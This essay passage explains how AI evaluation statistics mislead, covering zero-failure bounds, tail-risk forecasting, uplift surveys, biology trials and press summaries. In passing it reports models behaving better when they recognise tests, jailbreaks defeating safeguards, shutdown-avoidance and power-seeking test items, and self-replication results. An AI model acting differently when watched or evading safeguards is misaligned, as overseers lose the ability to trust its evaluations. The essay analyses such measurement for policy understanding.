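The rule assumes independent trials, and testers can easily overcount them. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.5, the model with extended thinking resisted all 200 attempts in every scenario. If there were 14 scenarios, that makes 2,800 attempts without a success, and the rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1% (3/2,800) on the success rate. But the successes against the standard mode were concentrated in a few scenarios, so repeated attempts on the same 14 are weak evidence about a fifteenth. For the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed within 200 attempts, n is 14 and the rule gives an upper bound of 21%. The exact bound is 19%, because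 the approximation is less accurate for small n. Anthropic described this test as saturated and said it would build stronger attacks.

The trials also have to resemble real use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to explain that observing no failures in these tests does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to consider the remaining failures and the evidence that the model can recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its failure rate in use could be above the bound no matter how many trials it passes.

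### Small shares of very large numbers

Rare cases can matter even without an attacker. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people every week.

That 0.15% measures how often a dangerous situation comes up, not how often ChatGPT handles it badly. If ChatGPT responded well to 99% of these people, it would still fail 12,000 people a week. Those failures would add only 0.0015 percentage points to an overall failure rate for all 800 million users.

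An ordinary sample wouldn't show how well the system treats these people either, because a thousand users chosen at random would include only one or two of them. Testers therefore have to write such conversations themselves or search for real ones, and a search can produce many false positives. Suppose an automatic detector finds every user at risk and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the rest. Each week it would flag the 1.2 million people it was looking for and about 800,000 others by mistake, which would inflate the count by two thirds.

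### Why 99% is so hard to measure

It would be reasonable to ask developers to report the tail directly, for instance by giving the length of task a system can complete 99% of the time. METR says that a 99% time horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Its note doesn't derive the number, but the rule of three gives the same one, since 300 tasks without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%. All the tasks behind METR's horizons up to May 2026 would not have filled one band. For a 99.9% horizon, the same rule would require 3,000 tasks in each band.

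Task diversity matters because a system may be reliable on all but one unusual type of task. If the suite omits that type, three hundred passes won't reveal the weakness. Long tasks are also expensive to write and to time.

Mistakes in the tasks also make very high success rates hard to measure. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require the share of broken, unfair or wrongly marked tasks to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, a perfect system would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. Few benchmarks have so few errors. Flaws in one question in twenty, as in the Arabic tests for Jais 3, move an average by a few points but make a 99% figure meaningless.

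### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The rule of three treats all trials without a failure alike, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, used these near misses to forecast failures across many more queries than they had tested. A query that a model nearly always refuses may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful answer. They called this chance the query's elicitation probability, and measured it either by putting the same query to the model many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful answer.

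Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method uses only the top ten. It first converts each probability p into a score:

s = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. For many kinds of distribution, the share of queries above a high score s falls in a regular way:

log(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ c − d × s

Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten highest scores. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for s and convert s back into a probability.

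An invented example shows what this means in practice. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. About one in a hundred has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of all has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Those chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of queries grew tenfold. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third:

| Number of queries | Chance for the riskiest query | Basis |
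|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers and learned only that the average rate was probably below 0.3%. The developer learns from the forecast that 100,000 queries will probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once every 60 times someone asks it.

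The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries is answered once. If query i has chance pᵢ of getting a harmful answer, this total risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the formula for repeated attempts with a different chance each time. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was very likely to get a harmful answer.

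They tested the forecasts by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and using small sets of queries to predict the results of large ones. The models were older versions of Claude. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result in 86% of the misuse cases. A developer who expected 1,000 failures and might get anything from 100 to 10,000 would still have a rough guide to the safeguards it needed, which it could not get from tests that found no failures.

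For the riskiest query, over a range of sample sizes, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average, which a reader could not tell from either figure alone. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so many of these misses were probably harmless confusions between two tiny probabilities, such as one in a billion and one in a trillion.

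Jones and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which used the mean and standard deviation of all the scores instead of the top ten. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give developers false confidence. Typical queries were a poor guide to the worst ones, much as Gould's median was to the longest survivors.

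When the researchers instead had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each query at least a hundred times, which is closer to real use, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. On multiple-choice questions that tested whether models would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off, the forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice on such a question might not match what it would do in a more open-ended situation.

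All of this assumes that future queries will be like the ones in the test. That assumption fails when attackers change their approach after each failure, as Shade does, or when ordinary users find new uses for a system. The forecasts also depend on just ten queries, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. A small test may also not reach far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply.

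The forecasts may also be less reliable at the scale of real deployment. Jones and colleagues tested them over increases of up to about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They think this needs only slightly more extrapolation, because the distance is short on a logarithmic scale. That seems optimistic, since nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out. The oncologists' multiples also worked well until immunotherapy changed the shape of the survival curve. A developer could reduce the risk by applying the method to live traffic, as Jones and colleagues suggest, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive.

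## Average uplift and the people who gain most

Uplift is how much better or faster people perform a task with AI than without it. Readers usually see it as an average, which can also hide a tail, here the few people who gain much more than the rest. Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A finance minister who asks how much more the workforce will produce needs a total. A security minister who fears that AI will help somebody make a biological weapon needs to know about the few people whom AI helps most, and whether any of them could then succeed. The typical person's uplift is of little use to that minister, because the typical person doesn't want such a weapon and couldn't make one.

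### Three averages of the same four answers

Suppose a company asks four employees how many times as much work they get done with AI as without it, and they answer 1, 2, 4 and 32. The median is 3, halfway between 2 and 4. The mean is 39 divided by 4, or 9.75. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 1 × 2 × 4 × 32, which is 4. The company could truthfully report any of the three as its average uplift.

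The mean gives the right total if the four would produce equal amounts without AI and their output adds up. The company then produces 9.75 times as much as before, and one employee accounts for 82% of it. But suppose the answers describe speed, and each employee has a fixed amount of work that used to take 40 hours. That work now takes them 40, 20, 10 and 1.25 hours, so the total falls from 160 hours to about 71, and the work as a whole gets done only 2.2 times as fast. If the company can't ship its product until all four have finished, it still waits 40 hours, the same as without AI.

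In its May 2026 survey of technical workers, METR notes that the geometric mean makes sense if people misjudge their uplift by some factor. If everybody's true uplift is 4, but half of them say 2 and half say 8, the geometric mean is 4 and the arithmetic mean is 5. The choice between the two therefore depends partly on whether the answers vary because people's true uplift differs or because people misjudge it.

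No average pins down the largest answer, as three invented groups with the same geometric mean show:

| Answers | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 32 | 3 | 4 | 9.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 256 | 1 | 4 | 64.75 |

### Anthropic's fourfold figure

The best-known uplift figure of 2026 comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI. The card reports that "the distribution is wide and the geometric mean is on the order of 4×." That passage doesn't give the highest or lowest answer, the median, or the wording of the question. According to METR, the company polled 130 people on Slack.

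A geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean unless all the answers are the same. These answers varied widely, so their ordinary mean must have been above 4, perhaps far above it. Anyone who takes the fourfold figure as the growth in Anthropic's total output is therefore understating what the staff reported. Most of the criticism, however, is that 4 is much too high.

Anthropic had given more detail about a smaller survey for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 16 respondents put their uplift at between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. As multiples, that is a range of 1.3 to 8, a mean of about 2.5 and a median of 2. This 2.5 is an arithmetic mean, so it can't be compared directly with the 4, which is a geometric mean. The geometric mean of the earlier answers must have been below 2.5, so the like-for-like rise in uplift was more than the roughly 60% between 2.5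 and 4, assuming that both groups understood the question in the same way.

### Whether the figure describes real output

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that outsiders can't tell what the staff meant by "4x". They might have meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, or as useful as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less. Or they might have meant that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

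That last meaning can produce a large number from a small benefit. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week making a website with AI. Without AI, the website would have taken 30 times as long, and the rest of the week's work would have taken the same time. The speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. But the academic would never have made the website without AI, and the website may hardly matter to their research. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think this way.

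Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview was worth about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast. It also thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4, though it offers no survey to support this.

Anthropic had partly anticipated the objection. It wrote in the card that personal productivity doesn't turn one-for-one into faster research, because testing promising ideas also takes computing power, and it put the overall speed-up in AI progress below 2. In February 2026, around the time of the Opus 4.6 survey with its median of 2, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%. The survey median and Amodei's figure could both be right, since the median is for individual people and his figure is for a whole company with bottlenecks.

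Redwood Research offers a rough formula for getting from one to the other. If staff work L times as fast and computing power stays the same, then

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is below 1 because faster staff still share the same computers. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Progress is about 1.75 times as fast with L at 4, and about 1.2 times as fast with L at 1.55.

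So even if the fourfold figure were true, Redwood Research and Anthropic would both expect less than a doubling. They disagree about how close a doubling is, which matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats one as a danger sign. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40. Redwood Research's formula requires only 5.3. Redwood Research also considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and at 0.7 an uplift of 4 would be enough.

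The margin is narrow enough that the choice of average matters. If half the staff had answered 2 and half 8, using their mean of 5 in the formula instead of 4 would raise the result from 1.75 to 1.95, just short of the doubling.

Anthropic later published more about the survey in its system card for Opus 4.7. Outsiders still can't check most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

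### Speed, value and the very high answers

In a note on how people change their work when they get AI, METR distinguished three meanings of uplift: uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. Its May survey then asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. The median reported change was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on which of three questions METR used.

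In the survey, people who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains in value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. They knew about an earlier METR experiment in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more realistic, but they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

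METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. It was suspicious of two others. A fifth did seem to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR couldn't judge the remaining two.

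These doubts hardly affect the headline medians, and they would change even a mean very little. If all seven had answered 10 when the true figure was 2, the mean of the 349 answers would be too high by only 0.16. But those seven answers are the main evidence about the people who gain most, and METR found no clear case of a tenfold gain in value among them.

Surveys are easy to run, and METR argues that they can cover questions that experiments can't. But only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. An experiment can measure results instead of relying on opinions. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which means training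 an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

The 1.8 figure compares one AI model with another, so it can't confirm or refute a fourfold gain over no AI. It also compares groups of people who each used only one model, so we can't tell how much any individual gained. The figure could be the same whether Fable 5 helped everyone a little more or a few people much more. The result comes from a pilot on a single task, which had the kind of clear numerical goal that suits AI systems.

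### Average and best results in biology tests

Anthropic used a different summary for nearly every biology test of Mythos Preview. When more than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, the company used the median for the lower of two danger levels. For the higher level, it checked whether at least a third of the experts gave a 4. It used the mean in a trial where biologists wrote a laboratory protocol. In another trial, where ten biologists planned a catastrophic attack, one sufficiently good plan could have been enough.

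The protocol trial shows how much this choice matters. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview, the newer model, made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6, but the best protocol in each group had two errors.

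Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the mean number of fatal errors had been below 1.8. Suppose one of the 12 people had written a protocol with no fatal errors and the other 11 had averaged 4.7. The mean would still be 4.3, well above the threshold, although one person would have produced a complete protocol. Anthropic also reported the best result, so readers of the card can see that this didn't happen, which they couldn't have told from the mean alone.

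Several of Anthropic's experts concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least, though one warned that users may be worse at spotting errors outside their own field. But the person who gains most is not always the most dangerous. A beginner can improve enormously and still fail, while an expert who needs only one missing step might gain very little by any average measure and succeed because of it. For misuse, it therefore makes more sense to ask how many people become dangerous with AI who would not have done so without it.

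### What a null result leaves open

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence about practical skill than a written protocol, since a lot can go wrong when someone carries out the instructions. It counts against the idea that those models turned ordinary beginners into competent laboratory workers. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weaker evidence about current ones.

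A trial can find no significant difference because it was too small to detect a real one. If the two groups here were about equal, each had 76 or 77 people. Suppose 5% of novices could complete the tasks without AI and 10% could with it. About four people would then succeed without AI and eight with it, a gap that luck could easily produce. A trial of this size would have only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even though AI had doubled the success rate. For an 80% chance, it would need about 430 people in each group.

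A benefit confined to a few people is even harder to see. Suppose AI turns one novice in 50 from a certain failure into a certain success and does nothing for the other 49. A group of 76 novices would have about a one in five chance of including none of the people who benefit. If it included one or two, their successes would look like those of people who would have succeeded without AI.

Gains and losses can also cancel out. If exactly 20% of people in a very large trial succeed with AI and exactly 20% succeed without it, AI may have made no difference to anybody. It's also possible that everyone who succeeded with AI would have failed without it, while an equal number failed because AI misled them. In general, if a share p succeeds with AI and a share q without it, the share whom AI turned from failure to success can be as low as p − q (or zero, if that is negative) and as high as the smaller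 of p and 1 − q. In this trial, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. More participants wouldn't narrow the range, because nobody can observe the same person's first attempt both with AI and without it.

This uncertainty matters for policy if the people who might misuse AI differ from the participants, for instance if AI misleads careless people and helps determined ones. If the two groups were alike, a government would care mainly about how many potential misusers could succeed, and that total is the same in both versions.

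### Luck among the top performers

Somebody will come top in such a trial even if AI has no effect, so the novices who did best with AI are not necessarily the people it helps most. Suppose AI has no effect, and the scores of 76 people follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best person will score about 74 on average. If half the variation between people is lasting skill and half is luck on the day, that person will average only about 62 on a second attempt. Part of what looked like a gain from AI was luck, and the rest was skill the person already had.

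The best performer in the group without AI also benefits from luck, so the fair comparison is between the best performers in the two groups. The groups must be the same size, because a larger group has more chances to produce an outstanding result. If each participant has a 10% chance of an outstanding result, a group of six will contain at least one 47% of the time, and a group of 12 will do so 72% of the time. In the protocol trial, Anthropic's internet-only group had six participants and its Mythos Preview group had 12, so if the best result had come from the Mythos Preview group, that would have been weak evidence on its own.

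A safer measure is a high percentile that the researchers choose before they see the results. Comparing the 90th percentile of each group shows whether AI has raised the top of the distribution, but not whether the same people would be there without it. If scores follow a bell curve, estimating the 90th percentile takes about three times as many participants as estimating the mean with the same precision.

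To find out who gains, researchers have to separate lasting differences from luck. They could measure everyone's skill, predict which group will benefit most, and randomly give AI to half of that group and half of the rest. But comparing the effect of AI between two equal halves of a trial takes four times as many people as measuring an overall effect of the same size. Or they could give each person several similar tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. Somebody who repeatedly does better with AI is probably not just lucky. In a laboratory, where one task can take weeks and people learn as they go, this would be slow and expensive. A cheaper compromise is to randomise the top performers from a first round again and count only the second round's results.

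Even the best-designed study can't measure how much AI helps people who don't take part. METR (2026) said in February that its later trial of software developers was probably missing the most active users of AI, who "may be of most interest". It attributed their absence mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, and partly to its own cut in their pay from $150 an hour to $50.

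## What survives in summaries for policymakers and the press

The briefing or headline that most people see can easily leave out the spread of an evaluation's results, because describing spread takes at least two numbers and giving an average takes one.

### OpenAI's 46%

OpenAI's researchers now hand much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports how often the agents complete tasks without human intervention. For tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, the completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

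Success also depended on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, the agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. These rates are not a breakdown of the 46%, because they cover eleven weeks instead of one month and are grouped by kind of task instead of length.

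OpenAI subtitled the report "The jagged frontier" and wrote in its one-sentence description that the agents' performance "remains uneven", which mentions the spread but gives no figure for it. In news coverage, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) led with the spread, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) led with the average. TechRadar used the average in the on-site headline of an article by Udinmwen (2026), but the spread in the headline shown when somebody shares the link on social media.

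| Text | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, one-sentence description | None | "Uneven", no figures |
| EconoTimes, headline and subheading | None | 79% and 25% |
| EconoTimes, article | 46% and 35% | 79% and 25% |
| The Rundown AI, headline | "Nearly half" | None |
| The Rundown AI, article | 46% and 35% | None |
| Udinmwen, headline on the site | "Nearly half" | None |
| Udinmwen, headline for social media | None | 79%, and "stumble" for core software engineering |

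The Rundown AI's article doesn't mention that OpenAI's agents were about three times as successful at one kind of work as at another, though it is careful in other ways. It explains that researchers changed what they gave the agents, and it includes a confidence interval for a separate METR estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

The shorter versions also describe a broader set of tasks. The article's first sentence refers to "delegated research tasks", those researchers chose to give to agents. The headline drops "delegated", and the picture's description says that agents "now handle half its long research tasks". If researchers delegated 40% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate would mean that agents finished only 18% of all such tasks without help.

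A summary that reports the spread can also be inaccurate. TechRadar's description for social media says that agents "fail 75%" of complex inference coding tasks. But the implied 25% success rate counts only tasks completed without human intervention, and some of the others probably succeeded after a person stepped in. OpenAI had reported in September that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that were also true of inference code, agents would have completed more than 50% of these tasks, with or without human help.

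Another TechRadar description says that researchers are "burning up to $23,000 a day" on agents. EconoTimes gives $23,000 as the 90th percentile in October and $2,400 as the median, so a tenth of researchers used more than $23,000 worth, and the highest figure could be far above that. These amounts are usage valued at OpenAI's list prices, not money anyone paid.

The rise from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret even with every caveat attached. Suppose agents always succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers raised the share of easy tasks among those they delegated from 22% to 60%, the average would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks, since OpenAI wrote in September that researchers were delegating more high-level work. In that case the agents improved by more than the average suggests. Reporting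 success rates for each kind of task in both March and October would help settle this and add only a few lines.

### From running time to research output

OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) produced a clearer mistake. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends 24 hours on a bug and fails to fix it adds three agent-workdays to the total.

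Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, opens by saying that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each human day. OpenAI had called the agents' running time "effort", which already sounded a little like work done, and the article's word "output" explicitly presents it as work done. A reader would reasonably conclude that OpenAI's research was going about four times as fast, but OpenAI warned in its report that the overall pace probably wouldn't keep up with such measures.

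This was avoidable, since *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026), published in eWeek the same day, explained that the 3.1 figure measured running time, not the productivity of three extra researchers. When the figure reached 5.7 in OpenAI's November report, The Rundown AI added that running time is little indication of the quality of the output.

The 3.1 is also a total for the whole organisation, divided by the total for its people. OpenAI's September report gives some idea of how much use varied between researchers. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If running time is spread in a similar way, most researchers were running agents for much less than 3.1 workdays a day. Neither news article could fit that in its headline, but either could give the two dollar figures in a sentence.

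OpenAI also left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of the September success rates, which relied on an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded. Suppose the agents succeeded at 40 of the 100 tasks that the classifier could judge, and it couldn't judge another 25. The published rate would be 40%, but the true rate for all 125 tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 52%. OpenAI stated the exclusion under its charts, where a hurried journalist could easily miss it.

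### The METR graph

METR's graph of 50% time horizons against models' release dates has circulated for much longer than OpenAI's 46%. Soon after METR's 2025 paper came out, Marcus wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the paper did not claim its findings applied to tasks in general, but that posts on social media did. None of the posts he had seen mentioned that a graph about software tasks might not hold for other kinds of thinking.

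Other people then used the graph in their forecasts, the best-known being *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might surpass people within a few years, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. Scholl (2025) writes in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* that METR's measure was the main input to the timelines forecast behind the story, which millions of people, including the Vice President of the United States, have read, watched or heard. Scholl was grateful that somebody had tried to measure progress, but thought the best forecasts had had "much more success at becoming widely discussed than at reducing this ignorance".

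Few of those millions probably knew how wide METR's confidence intervals were, or that the tasks all had clear instructions and automatic checks. The forecasters did know, and they published ranges more than a decade wide alongside the forecast. But people shared the story, which had to put each event in a particular month.

Transformer's critique of the graph argues that METR should have led with a different result from its 2025 paper. METR had also scored its longer tasks for "messiness", features that make a task more like real work, and no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. The critique adds that the paper would have had much less impact if this had been the main finding. That is probably true, but people would not obviously have been better informed. As a reader replied to Scholl, the trend was similar on the messier and the tidier tasks, so someone who saw only "below 30%"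 might have missed the rapid improvement. The low figure was also out of date within months, while the trend has continued.

By February 2026, misreadings of METR's time horizon graph were common enough for MIT Technology Review to call it the most misunderstood graph in AI. Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". Her colleague Thomas Kwa, who had helped create it, expected the "hype machine" to "strip out all the caveats" whatever METR did. Kwa had published a long note on the time horizon's limitations a few weeks earlier.

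*The November Revolution*, a chapter of Zero Shot Press' online book about AI, shows what Kwa meant. It gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and explains this as how long the system can work on its own before it needs human help, rather than how long the task would take a person. The chapter also omits METR's confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 hours, which makes a very rough estimate look precise.

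Corrections spread less easily than the graph they correct. The journalist Thompson talked to METR's staff, read their explanations and listed several major misunderstandings of the graph, but only paying subscribers can read the full analysis. The graph is free, and readers can see in a second or two that its line rises.

METR has since tried putting a warning in a title, where anyone who cites the work in full has to repeat it. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues ends with the warning that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's headline about the update left out that warning but included the caveat that the gains were on "verifiable tasks", which most earlier coverage of the graph lacked.

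### Two official reports

Governments have more time than journalists, and their reports are less likely to need an exciting headline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was written for them by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It came out in February, with an executive summary of a few pages. Four of the summary's findings treat spread in quite different ways:

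| Finding in the summary | Kind of figure | What appears beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier | 80% time horizon | A warning that performance is "jagged" |
| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week | Total | Over half the population in some countries, probably under 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America |
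| An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition | Rate from one event | No range |
| Developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons | Worst case, with no number | The extra safeguards that developers added |

The studies that the report cites contain fuller data for the first and third findings, and the main chapters cover adoption and biological weapons in more detail. A minister who reads only the summary will have a good idea of how unevenly people use AI, but not of how unevenly it performs. The word "jagged" is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify which jobs to keep away from an AI system.

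Readers also can't tell from the word "reliably" that the experts chose the 80% horizon. At that horizon, the system fails one task in five, which few employers would call reliable. GPT-5's 50% horizon was more than five times as long as its 80% horizon, so two briefings about the same model could give very different figures and both be accurate. The experts chose the more cautious figure, and adding "four times out of five" would have made that choice clear.

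The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its headline findings use several kinds of figure too:

| Finding | Kind of figure | What appears beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Models complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time | Mean | Just over 10% in early 2024 |
| A model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks for the first time | Best result | No success rate |
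| Testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, in every system they tested | Worst case | A 40-fold rise in the time needed, between two models released six months apart |
| Success in simplified tests of self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 | Success rate | No spread between tasks |

The second and third findings are tail results that averages hide, and the Institute deserves credit for putting them at the front. But a summary that includes a model's best result should also include how often the model achieves it. Completing an expert-level task once in ten attempts matters a great deal to a defender, who has to stop every attack, but very little to a company that wants to automate its security team.

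The 40-fold rise comes from comparing only two models, so it can't establish a trend for the whole industry. Testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one model and more than seven hours in the other. An attacker who can choose between systems will also go for the weakest. If nine companies' models took seven hours to break and a tenth company's took ten minutes, the average would be over six hours, but the attacker would need only ten minutes. The later chapters of the Institute's report add charts and discuss how safeguards differ between systems, but they don't include the task-by-task results readers would need to calculate the spread themselves.

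### Most likely years and median researchers

Forecasts lose information in a slightly different way, because people often mistake one summary figure for another. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly its authors' mode, the single most likely year. Their medians at the time were later, from 2028 to the early 2030s, but many readers took 2027 as the year by which the authors thought powerful AI would probably exist.

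The mode and the median separate whenever a distribution is right-skewed, as forecasts of this kind usually are. AI can't arrive in the past, but it could arrive decades from now. An invented forecast shows how far apart they can be:

| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 15% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
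| 2030 or later | 48%, at most 8% in any one year | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely year for the arrival of AI is 2027, but the median is 2029. If 2027 passes without the predicted AI, critics will probably say that the forecast failed, although the forecaster gave this outcome a 74% chance.

The confusion also distorts news about revised forecasts. In November 2025, Kokotajlo put the arrival of such AI at around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Someone who compared this with the title of *AI 2027* would count a delay of three years, but the delay was two years for an author whose original median was 2028. The authors later complained publicly about news reports that got their changing forecasts wrong.

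Expert surveys have the further problem that a median and a mean of the same answers can support opposite headlines. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Ten invented answers have the same median and mean:

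0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 41%, 60%

A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, that researchers on average see a 14% risk, or that four in ten see a risk of at least 10%. (In the real survey, 38% to 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question's wording.) Someone else could add that two of the ten see no risk. The list is less dramatic than any of these headlines, and it shows that researchers disagree too much for a single number to describe their views.

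Whether the median or the mean is better depends on the question. The median gives the middle researcher's answer. But a government that doesn't know which researchers are right, and so weights them equally, should use the mean, because a 60% answer from one researcher in ten adds six percentage points to the overall risk. The median would still be 5% even if the top four answers were all 100%.

This spread also differs from the one in Gould's survival curve, which reflects real differences in how long patients live. The ten answers are opinions about humanity's one future, so a wide spread shows that experts disagree, and collecting more answers wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

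The same survey shows how much a headline can depend on the wording of a question. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly identical, the date was 2116, 69 years later. The paper's abstract at least includes the 10% chance by 2027 for the first question, along with the 50% chance by 2047. The 10% date is more useful to someone who has to prepare for early arrival, but a summary can easily omit it.

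### The case for a single number

People who write summaries can reply that their critics ignore how little time readers have. A minister may spend only five minutes on a briefing and never read a distribution, while a single number is easy to remember and repeat. METR's rising line got the attention of people who would never have opened a paper about how task difficulty varies, and it correctly showed the most important thing, that AI systems were improving very fast.

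Sometimes the reader also needs the average. For a minister who wants to know how soon AI might speed up AI research, the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is more informative than the gap between 79% and 25%, which doesn't show whether anything is changing. EconoTimes' headline, that success rates "vary by task", is accurate, but it would also have been accurate in March, so it doesn't convey the rise.

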